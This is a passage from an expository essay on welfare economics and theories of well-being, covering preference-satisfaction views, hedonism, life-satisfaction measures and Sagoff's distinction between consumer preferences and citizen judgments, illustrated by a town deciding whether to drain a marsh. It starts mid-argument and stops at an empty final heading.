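Mark Overvold proposed counting a desire only if what is desired cannot obtain at a time unless the person exists at that time. On this test, the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit the sympathetic person, because the stranger could recover without that person existing. Nor can anything that happens after people die benefit them. The test also implies that a devoted fan doesn't benefit when the team wins, since the team could win without the fan existing, and Heathwood thinks this is wrong. The result also depends on how a desire is worded. Ingrid's desire that the marsh survive fails the test, while a desire to live in a town that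 has kept its marsh passes, and she may hardly notice the difference between them.

Heathwood prefers to count a satisfied desire only if the person is aware that it has been satisfied. The fan watches the match, so the win counts, while the cure counts only if the person who wanted it hears about it. This fits both cases, but it implies that the man whose wife has an affair is unharmed if he never finds out. Some philosophers consider him harmed anyway, and others accept that the unknown cure is a benefit. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, asks instead for whose sake a person wants something. A parent can want a child to win a prize for the child's sake or for the parent's own. If only desires held for one's own sake count, the fan can benefit from the win and the stranger's cure can be left out.

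Barrett's test seems to draw the line in a better place than Overvold's because it does not depend on whether the desired event involves the person. But it is hard to apply to survey answers, since we cannot tell from Ingrid's $250 whether she wants the marsh preserved for her own sake, her neighbours' or nobody's.

### Self-sacrifice

Overvold's best-known objection concerns a man who wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive private college. He cannot afford it, but he has a large life insurance policy. After careful thought he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. His sons go to college and lead happy lives.

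The father seems to have sacrificed himself, but on the ranking version he has not. Self-sacrifice must be voluntary, the agent must know what it involves, and some alternative must have been better for them. Overvold assumed that if the father acts voluntarily, he does what he most prefers. If he also knows all the facts, his preference is an informed one. The ranking version then implies that he chose the life that was best for him, so no alternative would have been better for him. The same reasoning applies to every case, which makes self-sacrifice impossible by definition. Brandt, who had defended a desire theory, accepted the objection and concluded that satisfying some of a person's desires does not add to their welfare.

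Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, answers with the adding version of the theory. Had the father lived, he would have felt guilty about his sons for a time, then spent many years getting other things he wanted. That life could easily have contained a larger balance of satisfaction than the one he chose. He therefore preferred a life that was worse for him, and the theory can say so without restricting which desires count.

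One might object that a man who vividly understood all this would have preferred the longer life. Heathwood's counterexample is a good Samaritan who must choose between a life of decadence while everyone else is miserable and a life of toil in which everyone else flourishes. If she chose decadence, she would enjoy it and not mind the others' misery. She knows that it would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses toil.

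A harder case for Heathwood involves only a single evening. Alice badly wants to go dancing on Friday night, but she volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. If she most wants to be at the soup kitchen all evening, she seems to get more satisfaction there than she would from dancing. Heathwood replies that we must consider the desires she would have had at the disco, which might have been much stronger once the music started. If she would instead have spent the evening wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is not obvious that she gave anything up. The reply is convincing for Alice, although it makes the size of a sacrifice depend on desires the person never has.

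The adding version also has a problem that the ranking version avoids. Parfit imagines offering to inject someone with an addictive drug and supply them with it for life. They would wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The drug gives no pleasure worth mentioning, but each dose satisfies a strong desire, so the total rises every day. Few people would accept. Parfit concluded that the theory should consider people's preferences about their lives as a whole, which leads back to the case of the father. Heathwood, in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, suggests counting only desires for things that genuinely attract a person, not mere dispositions to get them. On that view the doses add little, and someone who does their duty grudgingly benefits little from doing it.

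Heathwood uses a different argument for desires that seem merely pointless, such as the desire of John Rawls's imaginary man, who wants only to count blades of grass. Heathwood accepts that such a life may lack excellence or dignity, but treats those as separate standards from well-being. He argues that a man who counts grass all day and loves it has a high level of well-being, and that stopping him would harm him. This will not persuade critics who think the man's life goes badly for him, but they need to explain why it lacks well-being and not just something else, such as excellence or dignity.

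Welfare economics cannot easily use these defences, because economists usually have only a ranking of options, all things considered. The defences also need the strength of desires at different times, including desires that people would have had in other circumstances, or a distinction between attraction and mere motivation. Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that anyone who defines welfare by preferences should use total rankings of this kind. If preferences left out moral commitments, keeping a commitment against one's preferences would always make one worse off, and he thinks it sometimes does not. But total rankings include the father's love for his sons, and Hausman concludes that well-being does not consist in satisfying these rankings, even when they are informed and rational.

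### The 2025 defence

Fumagalli defends a modest version of informed preferences. He gives up ideal preferences, the ones people would have with complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning, and he thinks Sobel's and Rosati's objections apply only to those. His version requires accurate information about the available options and reasonable consistency. How much of each is enough can vary with the person and the choice.

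He then answers five objections, two of which come mainly from the economist Robert Sugden and his colleagues. They deny that people have an inner rational agent with consistent preferences beneath their mistakes, and they doubt that economists could reconstruct such preferences anyway. Fumagalli replies that one can set conditions on preferences without supposing any inner agent. He cites a method developed by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in which one option is better for a person than a second if the person never chooses the second when both are available. Where choices depend on irrelevant details, the options are left unranked unless there is evidence of a definite mistake. If Tom would pay $200 for his view under one wording of the question and $150 under another, an economist can report a range without looking for a true figure. This is a good answer, though Bernheim concedes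 that the method may settle little when people's choices are very inconsistent.

Two other objections are that economists use "preference" in conflicting senses, and that welfare should rest on something more basic, such as desires. Fumagalli answers that different senses suit different purposes, and that desire theorists also disagree about whether to count actual, informed or ideal desires. Both answers show that rival approaches have no advantage, which is enough to defend the preference-based approach.

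He responds less successfully to the objection that preferring something, however well informed one is, does not make it good for one. He replies, in part, that satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than satisfying mistaken ones. But if well-being simply consisted in satisfying informed preferences, there would be no separate payoffs for their satisfaction to bring. The observation fits the evidential view at least as well. His flexible standard of information has a related weakness. Someone has to decide how much Ingrid must know before her preference about the convent counts, and if the answer is "enough to choose what is good for her", then her preference does not define her good.

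Fumagalli mentions the cases of remote preferences and self-sacrifice but does not try to resolve them. He points out that most cases do not raise such disputes, that other theories have disputed cases too, and that defenders of informed preferences can disagree about these. Leaving them unresolved is reasonable when judging whether Ron should take medicine A, but it is little help to the council, because Ingrid's preference is one of the disputed cases.

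### What information cannot repair

Counting only informed preferences works well in the cases of the pie, the pneumonia and Rosa's possible mistake about her wages. It works in Lena's case only if knowing more would change what she wants. The cases of the stranger and the father raise a problem of scope, since both preferences could be perfectly informed and still be about other people's lives. Ingrid's preference about the marsh raises the same problem, however well informed she is.

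A theory of well-being can handle this by counting only some preferences, as Overvold and Barrett propose. But then a unanimous preference no longer guarantees that anyone benefits. Suppose everyone in the town would rather pay to save a distant forest that none of them will ever see or hear about again. The preference version of the weak Pareto principle implies that paying is socially better. Yet if the forest's survival doesn't improve their own lives, each person has less money and no gain in well-being.

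## What could measure well-being instead?

The claim that the townspeople gain nothing by saving the distant forest requires an idea of well-being other than getting what one prefers. The main alternatives are pleasure, satisfaction with one's life, and lists of goods such as health. A council that adopted one of these standards would need to collect different information and would sometimes decide differently about the marsh.

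### Pleasure

According to hedonism, a person's well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Bentham called pleasure "the only good". Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, says utilitarians mostly assumed that well-being is happiness, without developing this into a theory of welfare.

In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1990) argues that only feelings ultimately matter. He begins with a world that never contains any conscious beings, and thinks nothing could matter morally there. He then imagines beings who perceive things but cannot feel happy or miserable, and thinks nothing would matter in their world either. He reasons that if something could matter in our world without affecting anyone's feelings, it should also matter in theirs.

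The last step is doubtful. Even if friendship can benefit only creatures with feelings, part of the benefit might lie in having a real friend, not just in the pleasure of believing that one has.

Ng thinks people's preferences differ from what would make them happiest when they make mistakes, act irrationally or care about others. He describes a man who votes for a party because it will help most people, knowing that he would be happier under its rival. Ng would count the man's happiness rather than his preference in the social sum, because the sum already includes everyone else's happiness.

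A hedonist council would need to know how people feel from moment to moment. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed adding up how good or bad each moment feels, and called the total "objective happiness". Researchers can collect such data by asking people to list the previous day's events and rate their feelings during each. The philosopher Gil Hersch points out in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* that the results can differ sharply from people's preferences. Hersch cites a 1996 study of colonoscopy patients by Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman. Patients' later judgments of the procedure had almost no correlation with its length (0.03), but a much higher correlation (0.67) with the average of the worst pain they reported and their mean pain over the last three minutes.

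Suppose one procedure lasts five minutes, with pain of 8 in each minute. Another has the same five minutes followed by three more at 2. The total pain is 40 in the short procedure and 46 in the long one. But the average of the worst and final pain, which predicts patients' judgments, is 8 for the short procedure and 5 for the long one, so patients may prefer the procedure with more total pain.

The best-known objection to hedonism is a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. He described a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, while you floated in a tank believing that it was all real. Many people say they would refuse, even if life in the machine would be more pleasant. A hedonist can answer that these people care about things besides their own well-being, as the father with the life insurance did. But the hedonist must still say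 that a life of complete deception is as good for the person as a real life that feels the same, which is hard to believe.

Some economists have proposed that welfare economics should aim at happiness. Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, disagrees because he thinks "happiness" is too ambiguous and the objections to identifying it with welfare are too serious. Surveys use the word for different things, including a passing mood and a judgment of one's whole life. Hausman also rejects Kahneman's approach of adding up momentary feelings. He accepts that information about happiness is sometimes useful, but concludes that economists do better to measure welfare by preferences, even though he denies that welfare consists in satisfying them.

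### Life satisfaction

A council could measure how residents judge their own lives instead of recording their feelings. The World Values Survey, for example, asks people "how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?" Some economists want to turn the answers into a unit for policy, the well-being-adjusted life year (WELLBY). *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) explains that the WELLBY weights each year of life by the person's satisfaction score.

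Suppose the resort would raise Rosa's score from 5 to 7 for three years, a gain of 6 WELLBYs, and would lower Tom's from 8 to 7 for ten years because he would lose his view, a loss of 10. The council would then keep the marsh. But this calculation assumes that the step from 7 to 8 is worth the same as the step from 5 to 6, and that Rosa and Tom mean the same thing by a 7.

A more basic problem is that someone's score depends on the standard they apply, which can change while their life stays the same. Hersch cites Amartya Sen's example of a beggar who has learned to be satisfied with very little. He also cites experiments from the 1980s in which people reported being happier with their lives as a whole after finding a dime on a copying machine. Later researchers have mostly found weaker effects of mood, so passing moods are probably a smaller problem than people getting used to hardship.

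People also differ in how happy they would ideally be. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports that 97% of participants would ideally be happy rather than unhappy, but that the highest ideals tend to occur in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. A government that tried to raise everyone's happiness score to the maximum might be pursuing something many of its citizens do not want.

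The question is also broad enough for moral views to affect the answer. If Ingrid rates her life lower because the town has drained the marsh, the council cannot tell whether her life is going worse for her or whether she is making a moral complaint.

### Lists of goods

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include health, knowledge, friendship and achievement. Officials can measure some of these fairly directly. Hersch's examples include life expectancy, literacy, crime rates, urban green space and the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income.

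Lists deal well with some of the cases that trouble the other theories. The beggar is badly off because he lacks food and shelter, however satisfied he is, and a person in Nozick's machine has no real friends. But someone has to choose the items and decide how much each is worth. If the town can afford a clinic or a library but not both, it has to decide how much health matters compared with knowledge.

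The deeper objection is that a person might feel nothing for an item on the list, as Tom feels nothing for opera. A list theorist can reply that enjoyment is also on the list, so opera benefits Tom less than it benefits an opera lover. This reduces the problem, but the theorist must still say that opera benefits Tom to some extent.

Critics also complain that on these theories people have no authority over their own good, however carefully they have thought about it. The blog post *confusing welfare and happiness* (2009) replies that people lack this authority under hedonism too. If someone cares more about knowing the truth than about being happy, a hedonist will say that this person is wrong about what is good for them.

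### Do people choose what would make them happier?

If people always chose what they expected to make them happiest, it would matter much less whether we measured well-being by preferences or by happiness. Many economists who use happiness surveys assume something like this. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested the assumption on 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 1,000 American adults in a nationally representative sample, and 633 Cornell students.

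The researchers described pairs of options, using 13 scenarios in all. One was a choice between a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six. Most respondents said both which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, but agreement varied a good deal:

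| Choice and respondents | Same answer to both questions | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more income, national sample | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income, Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| More sleep or more income, students | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Apple or orange, students | 95% | 3% | 2% |
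| Following an interest or a practical career, students | 62% | 35% | 3% |

The student figures leave out those who expected to be equally happy either way. Agreement was highest for the choice between the apple and the orange, which the researchers included to check their method. Among the students, happiness explained choices least well in scenarios modelled on important decisions in their own lives.

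Mistakes do not seem to explain why some people choose the less happy option. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about such answers, only 7% said that any of theirs were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them. Weakness of will does not seem to explain the results either. The researchers also asked many respondents what they would want themselves to choose, and the main findings held when they used those answers instead.

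The students also rated each option on 11 other aspects of life. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice. But among options that promised equal happiness, students tended to choose the one that offered more sense of purpose, control over their lives, family happiness or social status.

The choices were hypothetical, and asking someone both questions may encourage different answers. When the researchers put the two questions to different people, the average gap between the share who would choose an option and the share who expected it to make them happier fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

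The same four economists later studied a real choice in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). They surveyed 561 students from 23 American medical schools who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training programmes. The students had spent months on this decision, and the matching system gave them good reason to rank the programmes honestly. They rated their top four programmes on expected well-being and on nine features, such as prestige and social life.

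When students predicted that they would be happier during training at one of two programmes, they preferred that programme 71% of the time. The figure was 77% for predicted life satisfaction and 80% for a question that asked them to place their lives on a ladder from worst possible to best possible. But students gave more weight to prestige and to how well the programme suited their partner, and less to social life, in their rankings than in their predictions of well-being.

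Two measures can rank most pairs of options the same way and still weigh the features differently. Suppose a student's choices give prestige twice the weight of social life, while her happiness depends twice as much on social life as on prestige. A programme that scores 8 on both will beat one that scores 5 on both by either measure. But if one programme scores 9 for prestige and 4 for social life, and another scores 5 and 8, she will choose the first, by 22 to 18, though the second would make her happier, by 21 to 17. Policies often trade one good for another in this way.

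The difference also affects estimates in money. In all seven of the 2012 scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their well-being. So if an economist uses a life-satisfaction survey to estimate how much extra income would make up for Tom's lost view, the estimate will probably be more than Tom would pay to keep the view.

In *Would you choose to be happy?*, Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) asked nearly 13,000 people in Britain and the United States to trade happiness against income, physical health, family, career success and education. They report that, on average, people preferred happiness to every other attribute except health, and preferred feeling good to being satisfied with their lives. Benjamin and colleagues, by contrast, found that life satisfaction matched choices more closely than happiness did. These findings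 may be compatible, since people judging their whole lives probably consider their careers, families and whatever else guides their choices.

The surveys make it hard to treat happiness scores as a measure of what people would prefer if they made no mistakes. The general reason Adler (2013) gives in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* is that people have preferences about things other than their own states of mind. But none of this settles which measure is right. A hedonist can say that students who pick the practical career knowingly give up some well-being, while a preference theorist can say that their choice shows what is better for them.

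### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson think economists can keep using preferences without deciding which theory of well-being is correct. On their evidential view, someone's preferences are a reliable sign of what is good for them if the person is concerned with their own interests and is a reasonably good judge of what will serve them. Good judgment here requires accurate information about the options.

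Tom's $200 seems to meet both conditions, because he wants the view for himself and knows what it is like. Ingrid's $250 fails the first condition, and Rosa's $300 fails the second if she is wrong about the wages.

Economists often assume that the first condition holds. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that researchers who use people's stated choices in surveys to value medical treatments have assumed that these choices reflect self-centred preferences. Yet health economists have sometimes used the same kind of survey to study people's preferences about fairness in health, which are not self-centred.

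To know when the conditions hold, officials need some idea of what is good for people. Hausman thinks platitudes are enough, for example that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. Hersch suggests a charitable reading in which officials use platitudes to learn in what kinds of situation people choose well. They then trust people's choices in similar situations where no platitude applies, such as choosing between cotton and polyester school uniforms.

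Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that this defence is incomplete. Even if preferences are evidence of well-being, Hausman and McPherson would still need to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough to guide policy, or at least the best evidence available.

Hersch argues that they cannot show this without a theory of well-being. It is also a platitude that people can usually tell how well their lives are going, and this supports life-satisfaction surveys just as well. The choice of measure matters only when the measures give different results, but they may do so on something as important as economic growth. In 1974 Richard Easterlin reported that richer people within a country tend to be happier, but that the link between income and happiness is much weaker across countries and over time.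 Other economists dispute this, but if he was right, a government that measured well-being by income would put far more effort into growth than one that measured it by reported happiness. Hersch thinks that when measures conflict in this way, officials must commit to a theory of well-being, choose a measure for practical reasons such as convenience, or give up trying to promote well-being.

Hausman and McPherson could reply that their two conditions settle some of these disagreements. Patients who prefer the longer colonoscopy may have forgotten how much of it hurt, so their preference fails the condition about information, and officials can rely on the pain ratings instead. The beggar's low standards are also a reason to distrust his satisfaction score.

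This reply does not work for the students who would choose a practical career over a more enjoyable one. Most of them denied making a mistake. If they choose it to support their families, their choice may not be self-interested. If they choose it for status or a sense of purpose, officials have to decide whether those things are part of well-being, a question the evidential view was meant to avoid. Preferences therefore seem to be good evidence of well-being in ordinary choices about one's own life, but much weaker evidence where theories of well-being disagree.

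### Valuing opportunities

Sugden, who doubts that people have consistent preferences, would stop judging people's welfare altogether. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he proposes that economists assess how much opportunity people have to get whatever they might want. If one set of options contains everything in another set and something more, it gives a person more opportunity:

if S contains every option in T, then S offers at least as much opportunity as T

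This test works even for people whose preferences are inconsistent. If Tom would choose the view on Monday and the money on Tuesday, having both options is better for him, and no one needs to work out which choice expresses his true preference. The test also works for Lena, who stopped wanting to be a nurse because her town would not train women. Her opportunities grow when the town changes its rule, even if she keeps her cleaning job.

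Sugden argues that competitive markets do well by this standard because they let people make any exchange that all parties are willing to make. He also addresses his proposal to citizens who want to know what arrangements would be to their mutual advantage, not to an official trying to do them good.

Some people would rather have fewer options. Jack, who is trying to give up smoking, might be glad if the nearest shop stopped selling cigarettes. Sugden doubts that many people want others to restrict them in this way. The council faces a more serious difficulty, because most policies remove some options and add others. Draining the marsh gives Rosa the chance of a job and takes away Tom's chance to live beside a marsh. Neither set of options contains the other, so the criterion does not rank them. To compare them, the council would have to ask how much Rosa and Tom care about these options,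 or how much good the options would do them.

### Measuring and imposing

Measuring well-being by happiness or health does not entitle anyone to override people's choices, though many people reject such measures because they seem paternalistic. Officials who decide that Rosa would be happier without the resort job may feel entitled to keep her from taking it, but their judgment does not give them that right. A doctor can know that smoking is bad for Jack without being entitled to take away his cigarettes.

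Someone can reject preference satisfaction as a theory of well-being and still oppose interfering with people's choices. Ng thinks only happiness ultimately matters, but that governments should usually respect even preferences that do not promote it, because overriding them would encourage illiberal policies and do more harm in the long run. Others would instead oppose interference out of respect for people's choices.

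Defenders of informed preferences face the same charge. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction* points out that it conflicts with the principles of direct democracy to tell citizens that their true preferences differ from the ones they state. An official who chooses the medicine Ron would want if he knew more still overrules the choice Ron actually made.

Some worries remain even if we distinguish measuring well-being from imposing it. Suppose most residents want a fairground, but the council builds a clinic because that will do more for their health. Nobody has to use the clinic, but the council has spent the residents' taxes on its own view of what is good for them. That is milder than forbidding something, but it still needs a justification. The residents could provide one by voting for a council that promised to put health first. Ingrid might oppose that promise because it would give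 the marsh too little protection. She would then be voting on what she thinks the town ought to do, not on what would make her own life go better.

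## Are moral and political views preferences at all?

A pollster can record Ingrid's vote as a preference, because she ranks keeping the marsh above draining it. Some philosophers think her vote instead expresses a claim about what the town ought to do, which could be correct or mistaken. In their view, a council that adds this claim to Rosa's wish for a job has misunderstood Ingrid.

### Tastes, values and commitments

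Economists have long known that one person can rank the same outcomes in more than one way. Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) distinguished people's tastes from their values. A person's tastes are their ranking of states of society by what they would consume in each. Their values are their ranking of the same states when they also apply their general standards of equity. Arrow also counted the wish to keep up with richer neighbours among values, so the category is not purely moral.

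Arrow did not think the line between tastes and values was sharp. Someone who enjoys looking at a neighbour's well-kept lawn gets much the same pleasure from it as from their own. Arrow also compared a man's dislike of factory smoke on his land with the same man's distaste for "heathenism in Central Africa". Most people would count only the dislike of smoke, but both dislikes have the same form, and Arrow concluded that deciding which preferences to count is a value judgment. He thought a social ranking should draw mainly on people's values, whereas markets respond only to their tastes.

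In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes you feel sick, your concern for the victims is sympathy, and ending the torture would also make you feel better. If you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, but hearing about it does not make you feel worse off, your concern is commitment. Sympathy fits easily into a theory that links choice to the chooser's own welfare, but commitment does not.

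Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the distinction between sympathy and commitment depends on the person's reason for the choice, not on the welfare they expect from it. Ingrid may know that she will feel proud if her campaign saves the marsh. She still acts from commitment if she campaigns because she thinks draining it is wrong and would campaign even without the pride.

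### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff denies that a moral view is a preference of any kind. One of his main examples comes from a class he taught, in which students read a Supreme Court case about Mineral King, a near-wilderness valley in the middle of Sequoia National Park. The US Forest Service had decided to lease the valley to Walt Disney Enterprises for a ski resort. *The Allocation and Distribution of Resources* (2012), a chapter in a later edition of Sagoff's book *The Economy of the Earth*, describes a $35 million complex for 14,000 visitors a day, with a new 20-mile highway to reach it.

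Sagoff asked who had visited the valley, or thought they would while it remained undeveloped. About six students raised their hands. Others complained of the mosquitoes and the lack of movies. Many said they would visit the resort, as Keat (1994) recounts in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*. But when Sagoff asked whether the government should allow Disney to build it, almost everyone said no.

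If the Forest Service had gone by what these students wanted for themselves, it would have approved the resort. Sagoff thinks their view of what was right should take priority. His argument, which Keat reconstructs in detail, goes roughly like this:

1. As consumers, people seek what they want for themselves, and they don't have to justify wanting it.
2. As citizens, they judge what is right or best for the whole community.
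3. Such a judgment can be correct or mistaken, so other people can ask for the reasons behind it and assess it by them.
4. The amount someone would pay shows how strongly they want something, but not whether their reasons are any good.
5. Officials who put a price on a citizen's judgment therefore treat it as something it is not.

Sagoff calls treating moral and political views as preferences a category mistake, a term he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. He compares it to a court that asks jurors, before they have heard any evidence, which verdict they would prefer, and then works out which verdict has the larger net benefit. A school board would make the same mistake if it decided whether to teach creationism by finding out how much parents would pay for the lessons.

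In *At the Monument to General Meade* (2000), Sagoff describes a student who made the objection. To provoke a seminar at Gettysburg College, he proposed that the National Park Service auction the Civil War battlefield to the highest bidder, perhaps Disney. The student answered that the Park Service had an obligation to the soldiers who died there. Speaking as an economist might, Sagoff offered to find out how much she would pay for a policy that fitted her beliefs, so that the analysis could include her welfare. She replied that she had implied nothing about her own well-being in saying what society ought to do.

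In an earlier essay (1993), Sagoff turned this into a dilemma for welfare economics. If economists include views like this student's in a social welfare function, the total no longer measures how well off people are, because she does not claim she would benefit. If they leave such views out, they ignore most of what people say when they argue about public policy. He thinks economists avoid the choice by asking people what they would pay to protect whales, then treating the answer as the amount they would pay for the satisfaction of having protected them.

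Sagoff also notes that many people refuse to name a price when surveys ask them to value nature, and he takes their refusal as a sign that the question is absurd. But Keat points out that people also refuse to price things that matter to their own lives. Someone who would not put a price on a friendship may only mean that money cannot replace it. Tom could say the same about his view of the marsh without making any moral claim. So a refusal to name a price does not show that someone is speaking as a citizen, and the argument has to rest on the content of what they say.

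### Wants and judgments

The legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser made a related criticism of Kaplow and Shavell's very broad definition of well-being. As Kaplow and Shavell summarise it, he objects that they treat judgments as raw wants. If Jill likes chocolate and Jack likes vanilla, they have nothing to argue about. But Jill might choose chocolate because she believes that vanilla growers exploit their workers. If the growers treat their workers well, she has made a mistake, and she would presumably admit it if she found out.

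Economists who count only informed preferences can deal with that kind of error. It is less clear what they should do when people agree on all the facts and still disagree about what is right. Suppose Ingrid and a neighbour agree about how the draining would affect birds, jobs and incomes, but she still thinks it is wrong and he thinks it is fine. Each believes the other is mistaken, though neither would think someone mistaken for liking vanilla.

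Describing moral and political views this way assumes that there is something to be mistaken about, and Keat thinks Sagoff makes that assumption hard to defend. Sagoff denies that any method can settle questions of value and relies instead on the virtues of good debate, such as tolerance and a willingness to listen. But the example of the jury works because courts have rules about what counts as evidence. If people may offer anything as a reason, tolerance and listening will not make one verdict better supported than another.

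Keat proposes looking for standards that guide a judgment without dictating it. Scientists compare theories by their predictive power, their simplicity and their fit with other theories. They have no formula for weighing these standards against each other, but the standards still rule out many theories. Moral debate would need similar standards.

An economist might doubt that such standards exist and say that all value judgments are subjective. Keat answers that the economist would then have no better reason to recommend satisfying people's preferences than to recommend anything else, because the view that policy should satisfy preferences is itself a value judgment.

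### Morality as a constraint

Moral views might also differ from preferences in how they affect behaviour. Rabin (1995), in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, compares two shoppers who sometimes give up grapes because the growers may exploit farm workers. One cares directly about the harm, while the other wants only to enjoy the grapes but follows an internal rule against buying them when harm is too likely.

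Let v be the enjoyment of eating the grapes, a number between 0 and 1, and let q be the probability that buying them causes harm. Rabin gives the harm a size of 1. The shopper with a moral preference gets

v − q from buying the grapes, and 0 from not buying them

and so buys them if q is no higher than v. The shopper with a moral rule buys them if q is no higher than some threshold y, and then gets the full v, with nothing taken off for the risk of harm. If y happens to equal v, the two shoppers make exactly the same choices for as long as their beliefs stay fixed. Nobody could tell them apart by watching what they buy.

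They do differ in how they respond to information. Suppose v and y are both 0.4 and q is 0.3, so that both shoppers buy. Someone now offers them a free and perfectly reliable report on the farm. There is a 0.3 chance that it will reveal exploitation, in which case both will stop buying, and a 0.7 chance that it will clear the farm. With these invented numbers, their expected utilities are:

| | Without the report | With the report |
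|---|---|---|
| Shopper with a moral preference | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| Shopper with a moral rule | 0.4 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |

Rabin writes that "People pursue preferences; they seek to circumvent constraints." The shopper with the preference wants to read the report. The shopper with the rule would rather not read it, because the rule already allows buying the grapes and the report could only change that. If q were 0.5, the rule would forbid buying the grapes, and the same shopper would want to read the report, because it might clear the farm.

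Other people can therefore improve the rule-follower's conduct by forcing unwelcome facts on them, or by getting them to think about the principle before they know what they would have to give up to follow it. Merely making more information available can make their conduct worse, because the rule-follower may look only at the parts likely to be reassuring. But Rabin adds that people behave much more like the shopper with the preference if they hold themselves responsible for what they choose to find out, as well as for what they do.

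Rabin's distinction matters for measuring welfare. In his model, the rule-follower who leaves the grapes on the shelf loses the pleasure of eating them and gains nothing in return, but an economist who sees this choice might record a satisfied preference for avoiding harm.

But the model concerns people's own conduct when they are tempted, and Ingrid is not tempted to drain the marsh. Avoiding information can be a sign of a moral constraint, but asking for more information about the marsh would not show whether her view is a preference or a judgment. She would have a reason to learn the facts whether she wanted the marsh to survive or was trying to judge correctly whether draining it is wrong.

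### The economists' replies

The economist Raymond Kopp answered Sagoff's 1993 essay in the same year. He said that economists have never limited preferences to things like coffee and silver cars. People also care about how they and their society behave, he argued, and calling these concerns codes of conduct or personal ethics doesn't take them out of economics. These concerns also affect real choices, as when citizens vote to tax themselves to protect the local environment.

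Kopp's best evidence is that people trade off their moral aims against other things. He gives to charity because he thinks he should, but he gives less when money is short because he also thinks he should provide for his children. If moral views were wholly different in kind from preferences, it would be hard to explain why people act on them less when doing so means giving up more of something else.

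Kopp also argues that people benefit from acting on their ethical preferences. Sen had used the example of Richard Dudgeon, a character in a George Bernard Shaw play who is willing to hang in another man's place. Dudgeon denies that he acted from love or sympathy and says he could not put another man's neck in the noose. Kopp accepts that this was heroic but says that Dudgeon did what he preferred, and for his own benefit. Kopp thinks philosophers resist this conclusion because they want to decide for other people what makes a life go well, whereas economists follow Harsanyi in leaving that to each person.

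The economist Charles Manski defends an even broader view in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025). He is puzzled by Sen's complaint that welfare economics is too restrictive, because the basic concept of utility "places no restrictions on what individuals seek to maximize". A person may want society to be fair, or want to increase some inequality. Economists often assume that people are self-centred, but Manski treats this as a simplification they could drop.

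Manski also proves a result that gives economists a good answer to the Mineral King example. He considers people who care about both their own situation and equity in society, but whose individual choices have no noticeable effect on society as a whole. Under some further conditions, these people will make self-centred choices within any given policy, however much they care about equity. But if they could choose the policy, they might give up some of their own prosperity to make society fairer.

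We can apply the same reasoning to Sagoff's students. Suppose one of them would get 2 units of utility from skiing at Mineral King and would lose 5 from the destruction of the valley. Once the resort exists, she gets −3 if she goes and −5 if she stays away, so she goes. If she could decide whether Disney builds it, she would compare −3 with 0 and say no. A single utility function produces both answers, so we don't need to assume that she chooses as a consumer in one case and as a citizen in the other.

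In his book *Stubborn Attachments*, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that "what we want" is not enough to define the good, and that justice cannot be reduced to satisfying preferences. Robin Hanson, also an economist, defended preferences against Cowen in *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson agrees that most people's moral choices depend on more than what the people affected want. But if someone's moral choices are consistent, they imply a ranking, which Hanson calls the person's moral preferences. If the choices are not consistent, one can treat them as consistent preferences plus some avoidable errors. On this view, the ranking already includes whatever the person believes about justice and beauty.

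Hanson thinks this is useful because people often have to act without agreeing about morality. They can then look for arrangements, including moral trades, that each person prefers by their own moral standards. He adds that nobody in a political argument says their own moral preferences are too confused to deserve any weight.

Kaplow and Shavell make the most careful reply, because they do not count every moral view. They say people can have a taste for fairness, just as they can for art or wine. For example, someone may feel better for knowing that a vicious criminal has been punished. Analysts should count this taste by how much it actually matters to the person, which they have to find out by observation. But if no desire lies behind a view about fairness, Kaplow and Shavell call it "an opinion on policy or ethics" and do not count it as part of the person's well-being.

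Kaplow and Shavell also deny that they ignore mistakes. After a terrible crime, many people may want the suspect lynched and bitterly regret it later, so an analyst should look behind their first reaction. But they distinguish moral mistakes from mistakes about health. Someone who eats poison suffers even if they never learn what they ate, whereas someone who feels good about doing what they wrongly believe to be right still feels good unless somebody corrects them. The feeling is therefore what matters in measuring well-being, whether or not the moral belief behind it is correct.

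### What a ranking does not show

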